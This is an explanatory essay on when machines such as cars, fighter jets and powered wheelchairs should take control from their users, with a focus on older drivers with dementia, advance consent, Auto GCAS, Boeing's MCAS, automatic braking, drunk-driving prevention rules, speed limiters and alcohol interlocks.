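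Suppose a man's powered wheelchair stops at a kerb because its software predicts it will tip over. He is the one most likely to get hurt, so the rule lets him continue. If he hadn't noticed the kerb, the stop is as welcome as the bystander's hand at the bridge. But if he has crossed this kerb a hundred times, he knows more about it than the software does, and a chair that refuses to move could leave him stranded in the road. The chair would handle both cases if it stopped briefly, explained the problem and let him press the control again.

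The risk is also to others, because a heavy wheelchair could hit someone on the pavement. If designers blocked the user's override because of this small risk, they would take away a freedom that pedestrians take for granted. The chair should block the override only when it detects someone in its path.

### The dignity of risk

The man at the kerb stands to lose what disability advocates call the *dignity of risk*. Robert Perske, an American campaigner for people with intellectual disabilities, wrote about it in 1972. He argued that carers who shield people from every ordinary danger also deny them the chance to grow and treat them as less than full adults. Travelling alone on a bus is risky, for example, but someone who is never allowed to try it can't learn to do it. On this view, protection can harm a person even if they never have an accident.

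Critics worry that the phrase "dignity of risk" can excuse neglect. An understaffed care home could describe leaving a confused resident unsupervised on the stairs as respect for her dignity. The phrase also doesn't help staff judge which risks are worth taking, or what to do when someone can't understand them. The argument that people grow by taking risks doesn't apply to someone killed in a crash, and it is weaker for a person with advancing dementia, who may not remember a near miss long enough to learn from it.

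The other half of Perske's argument still applies to older drivers. A woman who has run her own life for sixty years can feel humiliated when a machine treats her as incapable, whether or not she has anything left to learn. But her dignity entitles her only to take risks that fall mainly on her. It can justify letting her walk to the shops on an icy morning, and perhaps letting her drive on an empty road, but not letting her drive past a crowded bus stop if she is unfit to drive.

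### Agreeing in advance

The woman could settle some of this herself while she is still able to. Soon after a diagnosis of early dementia, she might set her car to stop her from driving once her lane-keeping gets bad enough. If she later insists on driving and the car stops her, it would be enforcing her earlier decision.

Feinberg's theory supports such agreements. Arneson explains that, for Feinberg, the right to run one's own life includes the right to make commitments, so a past voluntary choice can limit what a person may do later. Someone who borrows money, for example, can't cancel the debt just by changing their mind. An agreement also lets the woman say which trips matter most to her and who should drive her to her sister's house. Planning ahead may also make stopping easier.

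By contrast, Feinberg's theory doesn't support a carmaker locking her out now on the grounds that she will probably be grateful later. Feinberg considers whether her choice is voluntary when she makes it, so her later approval doesn't turn hard paternalism into soft paternalism.

The main objection to advance agreements is that the person may later disagree with what they agreed to. Wilkinson describes John, who lived by rolls of the dice in his twenties and refused future resuscitation because of one. He soon gave up the dice but never revisited the document, and at 50 he collapsed at a party. Wilkinson draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that what matters over time is how strongly someone's memories, character and ways of thinking connect with those of their earlier self. When the connection is weak, deciding for one's future self becomes more like deciding for another person.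 Nobody would let John's husband refuse an ambulance because of a dice roll, so it is hard to see why John's younger self should be able to.

Dementia can weaken these connections within a few years. Wilkinson does not discuss dementia in detail, partly because a later self who lacks capacity raises further questions. But he holds that people should not do to a distant future self what it would be wrong to do to someone else. It would often be right to take the keys from another person who had become dangerous and could no longer weigh the risk. By that standard, the woman does not wrong her later self by arranging for her keys to be taken, whereas John's refusal could lead to his later self's death for no good reason.

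The agreement should carry less weight if she still has capacity when the car locks. She may have found that her symptoms are milder than she feared, or that she values driving more than she expected. Nobody else relies on a promise she made only for her own protection, whereas a lender relies on her promise to repay a debt. English law lets people withdraw an advance refusal of treatment while they have capacity, and a driving agreement could work the same way. If she has lost capacity, the case for holding her to the agreement is stronger, though she will still need another way to visit her sister.

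If a driver has become a danger to others, the car can stop her without her consent, even if she agreed to this earlier and has since changed her mind. Advance consent therefore matters most when the danger is mainly to herself, or when the evidence about her driving is unclear. For unclear cases, she could agree in advance to take a road test whenever the car flags her driving, and the car would lock her out only if she failed or refused the test.

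John's case also suggests some safeguards. The woman's agreement should name the evidence that would trigger the lock, so that she knows what she is accepting, and she should review it regularly, perhaps once a year. Her doctor should check that she understands it and that her daughter or an insurer hasn't pressured her into it. Ticking a box when she bought the car would not be enough.

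## How have machines that already take control performed?

Machines that take control today rarely do so under such an agreement, and most keep control for only a few seconds. The table covers seven kinds, from fighter jet software to wheelchair sensors in care homes. US law calls for one of them, technology to prevent drunk driving, but no carmaker has put it into production.

| System | What triggers it | How long it holds control | Can the person overrule it? | Record |
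|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-collision avoidance on F-16 fighters (Auto GCAS) | The aircraft is about to hit the ground | Seconds | Yes | 12 or 13 pilots saved, depending on who is counting |
| MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, original version | One sensor shows the nose too high | Up to about 10 seconds at a time, repeatedly | Only for a few seconds, unless the pilots cut power to a motor in the tail | 346 deaths in two crashes |
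| Automatic emergency braking | A collision is about to happen | Seconds | Usually, by steering or accelerating | 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, 9% fewer into pedestrians and cyclists |
| Emergency stop for an unresponsive driver | The driver ignores repeated warnings | Until the car has stopped | Usually, by steering or using a pedal | No good crash figures |
| Driver-monitoring lockout | The driver is repeatedly inattentive while the car steers | It takes no control, but withholds automated steering for the rest of the drive or longer | The driver already has control, but can't get the help back at once | No good crash figures |
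| Drunk-driving prevention | Alcohol above the legal limit, or signs of impairment | Undecided | Undecided | Not in production |
| Collision-avoiding wheelchair | An obstacle is close | Until the user turns away or the obstacle moves | Often not, but the user can go another way | Fewer collisions in very small trials |

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Some pass out in a hard turn, and others become disoriented or focus so closely on a target that they don't notice how low they are. The US Air Force calls these crashes *controlled flight into terrain*. They account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

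In September 2014, the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over just before the aircraft would hit the ground. Its designers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, describes the second rule as meaning that the system should activate only when it has to. Avoiding collisions is the system's main purpose, but ranking it last means that when the rules conflict, the designers would rather miss a chance to save an aircraft than endanger one that was flying safely.

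Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that combines an aircraft's position and performance with a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

A rough calculation shows how late that is. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres a second (about 560 mph) loses 125 metres of height every second. Suppose it needs one second to roll level. If its speed stays constant, the height it then loses while pulling up at 5g is

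(v² ÷ g) × ln[(5 − cos 30°) ÷ (5 − 1)]

where v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This comes to about 210 metres, so the system has to act at about 335 metres above flat ground, plus a safety margin. An aircraft that carried on diving from that height would hit the ground in 2.7 seconds.

Waiting this long makes a false revocation unlikely, because a pilot who dives on purpose will normally pull up sooner. A pilot who hasn't pulled up by then has probably passed out or failed to see the danger. In the threshold rule, waiting raises p, the chance that the person is unfit to keep control at that moment. It adds little risk because the computer reacts almost instantly. A car can't use this method to decide whether someone should still be driving this year, because that decision has no comparable last moment.

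Lockheed Martin credits its automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed's count appears to date from around 2020, so the total has probably risen. One student pilot passed out during a training flight over Arizona. The system rolled his aircraft upright and started to climb, and he then regained consciousness and pulled up harder.

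These counts are unusually good evidence that a safety system works, because flight recordings can show that an aircraft was seconds from hitting the ground and that its pilot was doing nothing about it. But a count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any needless manoeuvres. The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, but that figure describes the system's capability, not a measured reduction in deaths.

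Pilots can override the system, but this makes it only slightly less safe. A conscious pilot may have information the computer lacks, and the system will still intervene if the pilot is unconscious and can't press the button. A driver with dementia, however, could cancel her car's intervention when she has misjudged the danger.

### Boeing's MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres, the engines tend to push the nose up, which can make the wings stall (lose lift). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like the older models. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

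The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the original MCAS used only one on each flight. It could move the tail for up to about ten seconds at a time. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS started again. To stop it for good, they had to cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

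On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots countered MCAS, the software that was pushing the nose down, more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, cut the power to the tail motor, and landed safely.

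On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, failed shortly after take-off, and the plane's automatic MCAS software pushed the nose down. Pilots had known about MCAS since the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, and this crew cut power to the motor it used to tilt the horizontal part of the tail. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The two crashes killed 346 people, and US regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

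MCAS and Auto GCAS can both take an aircraft out of its pilot's control in seconds, but MCAS had nothing like Auto GCAS's rule to do no harm. MCAS pushes the nose down, which can be fatal if it happens needlessly just after take-off, whereas a needless pull-up by Auto GCAS usually takes the aircraft away from danger. Boeing limited how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated, but did not limit the total movement.

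To overrule MCAS, the pilots had to recognise the fault while the same bad sensor was setting off other alarms, remember which switches to use, and use them before the aircraft was flying too fast to recover. The Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS, so the override was close to useless to them. Designers who rely on human override as a safeguard therefore have to test whether ordinary users can find and use it in time.

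Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and shut itself off if they disagree. It now acts only once each time the readings go high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the column. These changes mostly limit the harm from a wrong reading. The woman's car needs similar limits, because a knocked camera could make it look as if she drifts out of her lane on every trip, and without a second source of evidence the car could lock her out because of the camera's error.

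### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras or radar to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the car is closing on it. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 15 metres a second (34 mph). Hard braking would stop it in about 14 metres. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would travel another 22 metres before braking, so she has to notice the lorry from at least 36 metres away. If she hasn't noticed it by then, she can no longer brake in time, but AEB can still prevent the crash until the car is about 14 metres from the lorry.

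The best evidence on how well automatic emergency braking (AEB) works comes from MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). MITRE, a non-profit research company that runs a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. Vehicles with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than those without it (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%). The reduction was 46% for the oldest models and 52% for the newest.

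AEB was much less effective at preventing crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Versions that can detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with these groups by 9%. AEB also prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes when the driver was 65 or over, when it was dark, and when the road was wet. The study doesn't explain the difference by age, but the difference means that designers can't assume AEB will make up for an older driver's slower reactions, especially when a pedestrian steps into the road.

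MITRE had no mileage data for the vehicles, so it couldn't calculate crashes per mile. Instead, it compared how often vehicles hit the one ahead with how often they were hit from behind, which their own automatic emergency braking (AEB) shouldn't affect. For example, if vehicles without AEB hit the one ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and vehicles with AEB do so 51 times, the reduction in crashes with the vehicle ahead is 49%.

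False braking could distort this comparison, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. Suppose this increased the number of times other vehicles hit cars with AEB from 100 to 110, and those cars hit the vehicle ahead 56 times. The method would still show a 49% reduction (56 ÷ 110 is about 0.51), when the true reduction was 44% (56 ÷ 100 is 0.56). MITRE accepts that the comparison may be imperfect, though nothing suggests that false braking is common enough to cause an error this large.

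The study also counted a vehicle as having AEB even if the driver had switched it off. It didn't measure injuries, which AEB could have prevented even in crashes it failed to stop, by slowing the car before impact. Systems that steer a car back into its lane prevented less than 10% of crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. MITRE suggests that drivers may be turning these systems off. If so, a machine that irritates people by intervening too often may protect them less than one that intervenes rarely.

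Nobody has a good count of false braking. Police reports record crashes, so they leave out false braking that doesn't cause one. Complaints give some idea. Hundreds of Nissan Rogue owners have said their cars braked for no reason, according to The Drive, a motoring site. But the number of complaints also depends on how many cars are on the road and how willing owners are to report a problem, so it can't be turned into an error rate.

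In 2024, NHTSA issued a rule that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars. Cars will have to brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph and avoid hitting cars and pedestrians in a series of track tests. The rule also covers how to test for false activation. A court challenge to it has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

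On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In early tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

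Almost all new cars already have automatic emergency braking, so the delay would mainly affect the stricter standards, which matter most for pedestrians at night. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes a road-safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary. The group also finds it hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking too.

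Cars tuned to brake for every faint shape at 90 mph would brake more often for things that aren't there, and an unexpected stop at that speed could kill someone. But if carmakers could have met the standard sooner, more people will die because of two more years of weaker systems. Data on false braking would help settle the matter, but the agency still has to ask for it even after issuing the rule.

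### Cars that stop for an unresponsive driver

Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Toyota, among others, sell cars that can stop themselves if the driver seems to have fallen asleep or passed out. The car may detect that nobody is moving the steering wheel or that the driver's eyes are closed. It shows a warning, sounds an alarm and, in some models, jolts the brakes. If the driver still doesn't respond, it turns on the hazard lights and slows to a halt. Some versions can move to the edge of the road first, and some call for help. In many models, the feature works only while the driver is using automated steering or cruise control.

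The warnings quickly test whether the driver is conscious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one driver in 1,000 who triggers the first warning has passed out, and that an alert driver misses any one warning 5% of the time. An alert driver would then miss three in a row only once in 8,000 times. If nobody responds to any of the three, the chance that the driver has passed out rises from 0.1% to about 89%. That chance would be lower if alert drivers tended to miss all three warnings for the same reason, such as loud music. Still, a few seconds of warnings can provide strong evidence that the driver has passed out, and an alert driver can cancel the stop by touching the wheel or a pedal.

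There are no good figures on how many crashes these systems prevent or how often they stop a car by mistake. Stopping is also risky, because a car standing in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. The systems also wouldn't help the 82-year-old woman, because she would respond to every warning and then keep drifting out of her lane.

### Lockouts that take away the machine's help

Some cars that can steer themselves on motorways monitor whether the driver is watching the road and warn her if she isn't. If she ignores the warnings too often, the car turns off automated steering, in some cases until she next starts the engine. As part of a recall in December 2023, Tesla began suspending its Autosteer feature for about a week after repeated lapses.

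Engineers call this a lockout. The driver loses the machine's help but keeps all the manual control she had before, and she now has to do more of the driving herself. People's reactions to a lockout are therefore weak evidence of how they would react to a car that refused to start.

Suspending the driver-assistance feature may not even make the next few miles safer, because it leaves the steering entirely to someone the car has just classed as inattentive. The argument for suspension is that drivers will watch the road to avoid losing the feature, but it is unclear whether this works. In April 2024, NHTSA began looking into whether Tesla's recall had been adequate, partly because the updated cars had continued to crash.

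If an older driver is less safe without automated steering and braking, a lockout that takes them away because she drives badly would increase the danger. Lockouts make sense for drivers who could pay attention but don't, and she may be doing her best.

### Technology to prevent drunk driving

Section 24220 of the US Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 comes closest of any law to requiring cars to assess their drivers. It requires NHTSA to write a safety standard under which new passenger vehicles must have technology that prevents drunk and impaired driving. According to NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a car could monitor how someone drives to identify whether they may be impaired, detect whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. If it detected either, it would have to "prevent or limit motor vehicle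 operation".

The technology has to be passive, meaning it works without the driver doing anything. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), stresses that it is not a breathalyser or an ignition interlock, the device some convicted drunk drivers have to blow into before their car will start.

Drunk driving does enough harm to justify a serious attempt to prevent it. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving a driver at or above the legal limit, about 30% of all road deaths. But NHTSA missed the law's November 2024 deadline for the standard. It has asked for public comments and received more than 3,000, but its February 2026 report contained neither a proposed rule nor a date for one. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off money for the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill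 Switch Plan That Could Stop You From Driving* (2026).

The main obstacle is accuracy. NHTSA reports that no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit, and that sensors still make too many errors near that limit. Driver-monitoring cameras are more common, but most are designed to detect drowsiness, distraction or sudden illness. The agency has not decided how accurate the technology must be.

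### How many sober drivers would a small error rate stop?

Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, so alcohol-detection technology that misjudged 0.1% of them would make 227 million mistakes. NHTSA's estimate for a system that is 99.9% accurate is lower, at "millions to tens of millions" a year, but the agency doesn't explain how it calculated this. The estimate may be lower because a sensor might almost never misjudge someone who hadn't been drinking, so most errors would involve drivers close to the limit.

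If the 0.1% did apply to every trip, a system would wrongly stop far more sober drivers than it would miss drunk ones, because drunk trips are rare. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. A system that was right 99.9% of the time about both drunk and sober drivers would stop nearly all of those trips, along with about 227 million sober ones. That is almost one false stop a year for each of the country's 240 million licence holders, and 36% of the drivers stopped would be drunk.

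The threshold rule might still allow this, though most people would find it intolerable. NHTSA values the deaths that alcohol caused on the roads in 2023 at about $165 billion, or roughly $1,300 for each drunk trip. Under the rule, stopping every flagged driver would do more good than harm if the average stop cost the driver less than 36% of $1,300, or about $470. Waiting for a taxi costs much less than that, but failing to get a child to hospital costs far more.

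This estimate is crude because it combines figures from different years, leaves out injuries, and assumes that every drunk driver the car stopped would stay off the road. It also depends heavily on the system's accuracy. If the system were right 99% of the time, it would stop about 2.3 billion sober trips a year, only 5% of the stopped drivers would be drunk, and the break-even cost would fall to about $70. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come anywhere close to 99.9%.

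A medical condition that caused a false reading one day, such as the tremor that resembles poor steering, would probably cause another the next, so some sober drivers might be unable to rely on their cars at all. The woman of 82 could be one of them. The law covers drivers who "may be impaired", and a system that looked for weaving and late braking could wrongly classify her as drunk. NHTSA acknowledged in January 2024 that telling different kinds of impairment apart remained a problem. A stop of a few hours deals with the danger from a drunk driver, who will be sober by the next day. But if the car stopped the woman for her usual way of driving, it would stop her again every morning. A rule written for temporary takeovers would then keep her from driving indefinitely, without a doctor's assessment, a road test or a hearing.

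NHTSA also has to decide what a car should do once it detects a drunk driver. If the car hasn't moved, keeping it parked is probably effective. The agency warns that stopping a moving car in its lane "may lead to significant unintended consequences". Slowing down and pulling over would avoid some of them, but the car would need to steer itself to a safe place.

### The "kill switch" rumour

Section 24220 calls for technology inside the car that responds to the driver's condition. Its definition of that technology includes no remote switch for the police or anyone else. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both explain that social media posts are wrong to claim that all new cars in the United States will have a "kill switch" from 2027 that lets the government turn them off. The date is also wrong,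 because carmakers would get at least two years to comply after NHTSA issued a final rule.

The rumour has a basis in fact, since the law would have cars prevent driving based on an assessment of the driver. People can reasonably object to that, or worry about who would see the data, without believing in a remote switch. NHTSA lists privacy, cybersecurity and public acceptance among the issues it must resolve before proposing a rule.

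### Powered wheelchairs in care homes

Care homes already take machines away from people they consider unsafe, usually without any help from software. A powered wheelchair suits residents who can't walk and are too weak to push a manual one, but it is heavy enough to hurt someone. About 65% of older people in Canadian institutions have a cognitive impairment, according to How, Wang and Mihailidis (2013), in *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments*. Many institutions have banned powered wheelchairs because of the risk, while others test residents first. A resident who fails may have no other way to get around alone.

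*Power Mobility Assessment, Safety Flow Sheet, and Guidelines* (Mortenson, Miller and colleagues, 2015) sets out a procedure for Canadian care homes to test whether a resident can use a powered wheelchair safely. It starts with an inspection of the chair, followed by training and a driving assessment. A resident who is capable may use the chair if she, or someone who decides for her, consents. After an incident, staff reassess her and try to solve the problem, and they take the chair away only if she is no longer capable. She can appeal if staff refuse her a chair or take hers away.

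This is a lasting revocation with many of the safeguards that a locked car would lack. Staff train the resident before they judge her, and after an accident they reassess her rather than ban her automatically. A blanket ban has none of these protections. Like taking away every driving licence at 80, it must produce many false revocations, because some residents with mild impairments can drive a wheelchair safely.

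Wheelchairs that avoid collisions could give some of these residents a third option. The one that How and colleagues tested uses a camera to measure the distance to obstacles. When something comes within about 70 centimetres, the chair stops and blocks movement in that direction, but the user can still turn away. After two seconds, a recorded voice suggests which way to turn.

On a test track, the chair stopped in all 100 approaches to a wall, a walking frame, a cane or a person, and never stopped in 20 runs without an obstacle. These results are good but don't rule out occasional errors. A system that wrongly stopped on 10% of clear runs would still have a 12% chance of completing 20 without a mistake. The chair was also moving at 0.16 metres a second, about an eighth of walking speed.

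How and colleagues then recruited five residents with mild or moderate cognitive impairment to drive around an obstacle course with and without the system. Only two finished the trial. One, aged 69, completed 10% of her right turns without a collision when driving unaided and 100% with the system. The other, aged 62, improved from 70% to 100% on straight stretches. Both had fewer collisions overall with the system, but its camera faced forwards, so they could still hit things beside or behind them. Neither got round the course any faster, and one followed the spoken advice only 56% of the time.

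An earlier trial shows why preventing collisions isn't enough. In *Qualitative Methods in Power Wheelchair Design for Older Adults with Dementia*, Wang, Kontos and colleagues report giving six care-home residents a power wheelchair with a skirt of sensors that stopped it when it touched something. Only two learned to operate it. One decided not to use it as his main way of getting around. The other kept it after the study and said he felt better for it, but he eventually gave it up.

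Of the other four, one seemed able to learn but chose to stop during training. Another became verbally aggressive while using the chair, so the researchers withdrew him from the trial to protect other residents. The last two couldn't drive without constant prompting. One had trouble starting and planning movements, and the other didn't understand obstacles. Software that stops a chair in time doesn't help a person decide to go somewhere or plan how to get there.

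Residents did better in a second study by Wang and colleagues, in which the chair used sounds, lights and joystick resistance to guide them around obstacles. All five learned basic driving within six sessions, and four wanted a chair like it. But one found the resistance too controlling and asked for a warning before the chair came to a full stop. The researchers simulated the collision avoidance, so the results show what people might accept rather than how well a finished chair would work.

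Too much help can also get in the way. How and colleagues describe CARMEN, a Spanish-designed wheelchair that constantly blends the user's steering with its own. All eighteen people with physical or cognitive disabilities who tried it completed a household course with blended steering, while some failed when the chair only prevented collisions. But users with high cognitive ability gained less from the blending, possibly because they resisted the chair's corrections. A setting that gives one resident more freedom could therefore restrict another, so staff would have to adjust the chair for each resident.

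These trials are far too small to show how many residents could use such a chair safely, but they do test taking control where the usual alternative is to refuse someone a machine altogether. A resident whose chair stops at walls has less control than other wheelchair users but much more than she had when staff pushed her everywhere. Wang and colleagues found that rigid care routines in the home limited how much independence the chair could give, since a resident who has to be back for a fixed mealtime or bath can't go far.

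## What can be done short of taking control, and how should control be given back?

A wheelchair that stops at walls still lets its user decide where to go. Some measures would likewise leave the 82-year-old driver most of her control. From mildest to strictest, they are feedback after a trip, warnings during a trip, restrictions on when, where or how fast she drives, and supervision of every trip. If she has to stop driving altogether, other people can still do much of what the car did for her.

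### Feedback and warnings

The Japanese city of Chitose runs a free monthly class for drivers aged 65 and over, which offers exercises, discussions about life after driving, and a drive with a professional instructor. The instructor watches for 25 minutes and explains any mistakes, then the driver practises for another 15. Sasaki, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Proactive Driving Transition Class on Extending Safe Driving*, compared 29 participants' scores on this drive with their scores a year later. On average, the scores improved considerably, by 0.8 times the standard deviation of the individual changes.

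The study had no control group, and the second test used the same route, so familiarity with the route may explain some of the gain. Only 29 of the 75 people who took the drive had results from both years, and they may have been the keenest. In a separate questionnaire, 40 of 71 regular participants had begun to think about when to hand in their licence, and 48 felt more confident about continuing to drive, which is a benefit only if their driving has improved.

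Warnings can also prompt people to think about stopping. *A Systematic Review of Effective Interventions and Strategies to Support the Transition* (Dickerson, Stapleton and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 937 older people in Western Australia, in which somebody suggesting that they stop driving or drive less was an important trigger. But only a quarter of those who had planned for stopping had changed anything in their lives to prepare. The woman may also forget a warning by the next morning, so she might want the car to send a copy to someone she has chosen.

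### Restricted licences

American states rarely restrict older drivers to driving in daylight, at lower speeds or near home. *Older Driver Compliance With License Restrictions* (Joyce, Lococo and colleagues, 2018) found such restrictions on fewer than 2% of older drivers' licences in Virginia and fewer than 1% in Florida, Iowa and Maryland. About three quarters of the restricted drivers were 80 or over.

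The effect seems to depend on the type of restriction. In Iowa, drivers' crash rates fell by almost a quarter after the state limited how fast or where they could drive, but a daylight-only rule made little difference. Many older drivers already avoid driving in the dark, so the rule may have banned trips they no longer made. Crash rates also fell in Maryland, but they rose slightly in Virginia. Regression to the mean could explain part of the declines, because a crash can prompt an agency to review someone's driving.

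Joyce and colleagues conclude that restricting drivers instead of suspending them doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Yet drivers with restrictions other than daylight-only driving, mostly limits on speed or area, had three to four times the crash rate of unrestricted drivers, so a lot of danger remained even if the restrictions helped.

Results from British Columbia look much better. *Do restricted drivers licenses lower crash risk among older drivers* used licensing and insurance records for every driver there aged 66 and over from 1999 to 2006. Restricted drivers had an 87% lower risk of causing a crash than unrestricted drivers of the same age and sex. The most common restriction limited people to driving in daylight and at no more than 80 km/h.

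The restrictions themselves probably did not prevent 87% of crashes. The researchers controlled for age and sex but not for how much people drove, so the figure could also reflect restricted drivers driving less. Drivers also had to keep their licence long enough to receive a restriction, so anyone who crashed and gave up driving before then would count only as unrestricted.

The earlier calculation assumed that a restriction could keep 70% of the benefit of a lock at 30% of the harm, but Iowa's speed and area limits prevented closer to a quarter of crashes. Using the same invented values for crashes and for losing the car, a restriction that weak would be the best choice for some drivers only if it did them less than a quarter of the harm of losing the car. A ban on motorways might be mild enough for the woman if her sister lives nearby.

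Most drivers seem to obey driving restrictions. Joyce and colleagues put recorders in some restricted drivers' cars for a month, and all of those drivers complied, though they knew about the recorders. A car could enforce the restrictions, but it would also stop a driver who had a good reason to break them, such as taking a neighbour to hospital at night.

### Speed limiters

Since July 2026, a court or Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has been able to require some reckless drivers to use a speed limiter instead of fully suspending their licences, according to the DMV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP)*. The limiter uses GPS to find the posted limit and stops the car from accelerating past it. Under Virginia Code's *Revocation of license for fourth conviction of certain offenses*, a driver convicted of racing four times loses their licence for five years, but the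 court can require five years with a limiter instead.

*States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that about 100 drivers have received limiters so far. Offenders who have a choice tend to prefer a limiter to a licence that lets them drive only to work. This suggests that even people who like to drive fast may care more about where they can drive than how fast. Supporters point out that many people drive with suspended licences, and that a limiter costs much less than jail.

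The limiter sometimes mistakes which road the car is on. Hurd describes the danger of a car on a 65 mph highway whose limiter places it on a nearby street with a 35 mph limit. Virginia designed an override for unusual moments in traffic, but it lets the driver exceed the limiter's cap by only 5 mph, for 30 seconds, twice each time they start the car. That gains about 220 feet on a highway, which might help with merging. But if the limiter is enforcing 35 mph by mistake, the override allows only 40 mph among traffic doing 65.

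The programme is too new to have useful crash figures. Hurd lists five other states setting up similar programmes, but according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (July 2026), only Virginia, Maryland and Washington, D.C. were expected to have them running by the end of the year. In Virginia, a driver can have a limiter fitted before trial, and the court may take this into account. A licensing agency could similarly encourage older drivers to come forward early by treating those who accept a motorway ban more leniently than those who wait until they crash.

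Limiters have a longer history in commercial fleets. The European Union requires heavy lorries to have them, usually set at 90 km/h. A fixed cap doesn't need a map, so it can't apply the wrong road's limit, but it also won't slow a lorry to a safe speed outside a school. Fleet limiters are easier to justify than one in the woman's own car, because the employer owns the vehicle and the driver accepts the limiter as part of the job.

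### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol interlock requires a breath test before every trip, and the car will not start without it. *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences* explains that the device also requires samples during the trip, in case someone else provided the first one, and logs every result. When a sample is due during the trip, the driver has a set time to find a safe place to stop and provide it, according to *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving*.

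Interlocks work well while they are in the car. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks* describes a trial that randomly assigned offenders to have an interlock or not. Of the 698 with an interlock, 17 reoffended (2.4%), compared with 46 of the 689 without one (6.7%), a reduction of 64%.

Most of this benefit seems to disappear when the interlock comes out. Reviews have found that offenders then reoffend at about the same rate as those who never had one, although the New Zealand Ministry of Justice mentions two later studies that found some lasting effect. An interlock stops someone from driving drunk but does little to change how much they drink. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving* therefore raises the question of whether offenders should have to show that they no longer need the device before it is removed, rather than keep it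 for a fixed period.

After a car has taken control from an older driver, the passage of time is poor evidence that she is fit to drive again unless her health or driving has changed. Three months without driving won't improve poor lane-keeping caused by dementia, but may be long enough for her to recover from an operation or change a medicine that made her drowsy.

An alcohol interlock can return control without anyone reviewing the decision, because a driver it stops at midnight can pass the breath test the next morning. A lock for older drivers would have no such quick test. A relative could supervise an older driver from the passenger seat, but couldn't reach the brake pedal in an ordinary car.

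### Programmes that help people stop

Few people prepare to stop driving. Dickerson and colleagues cite an American survey of 874 older adults, three quarters of whom found it hard to believe they would ever stop driving. But another study they cite estimated that male drivers aged 70 to 74 would eventually depend on other transport for about seven years, and female drivers of that age for about ten.

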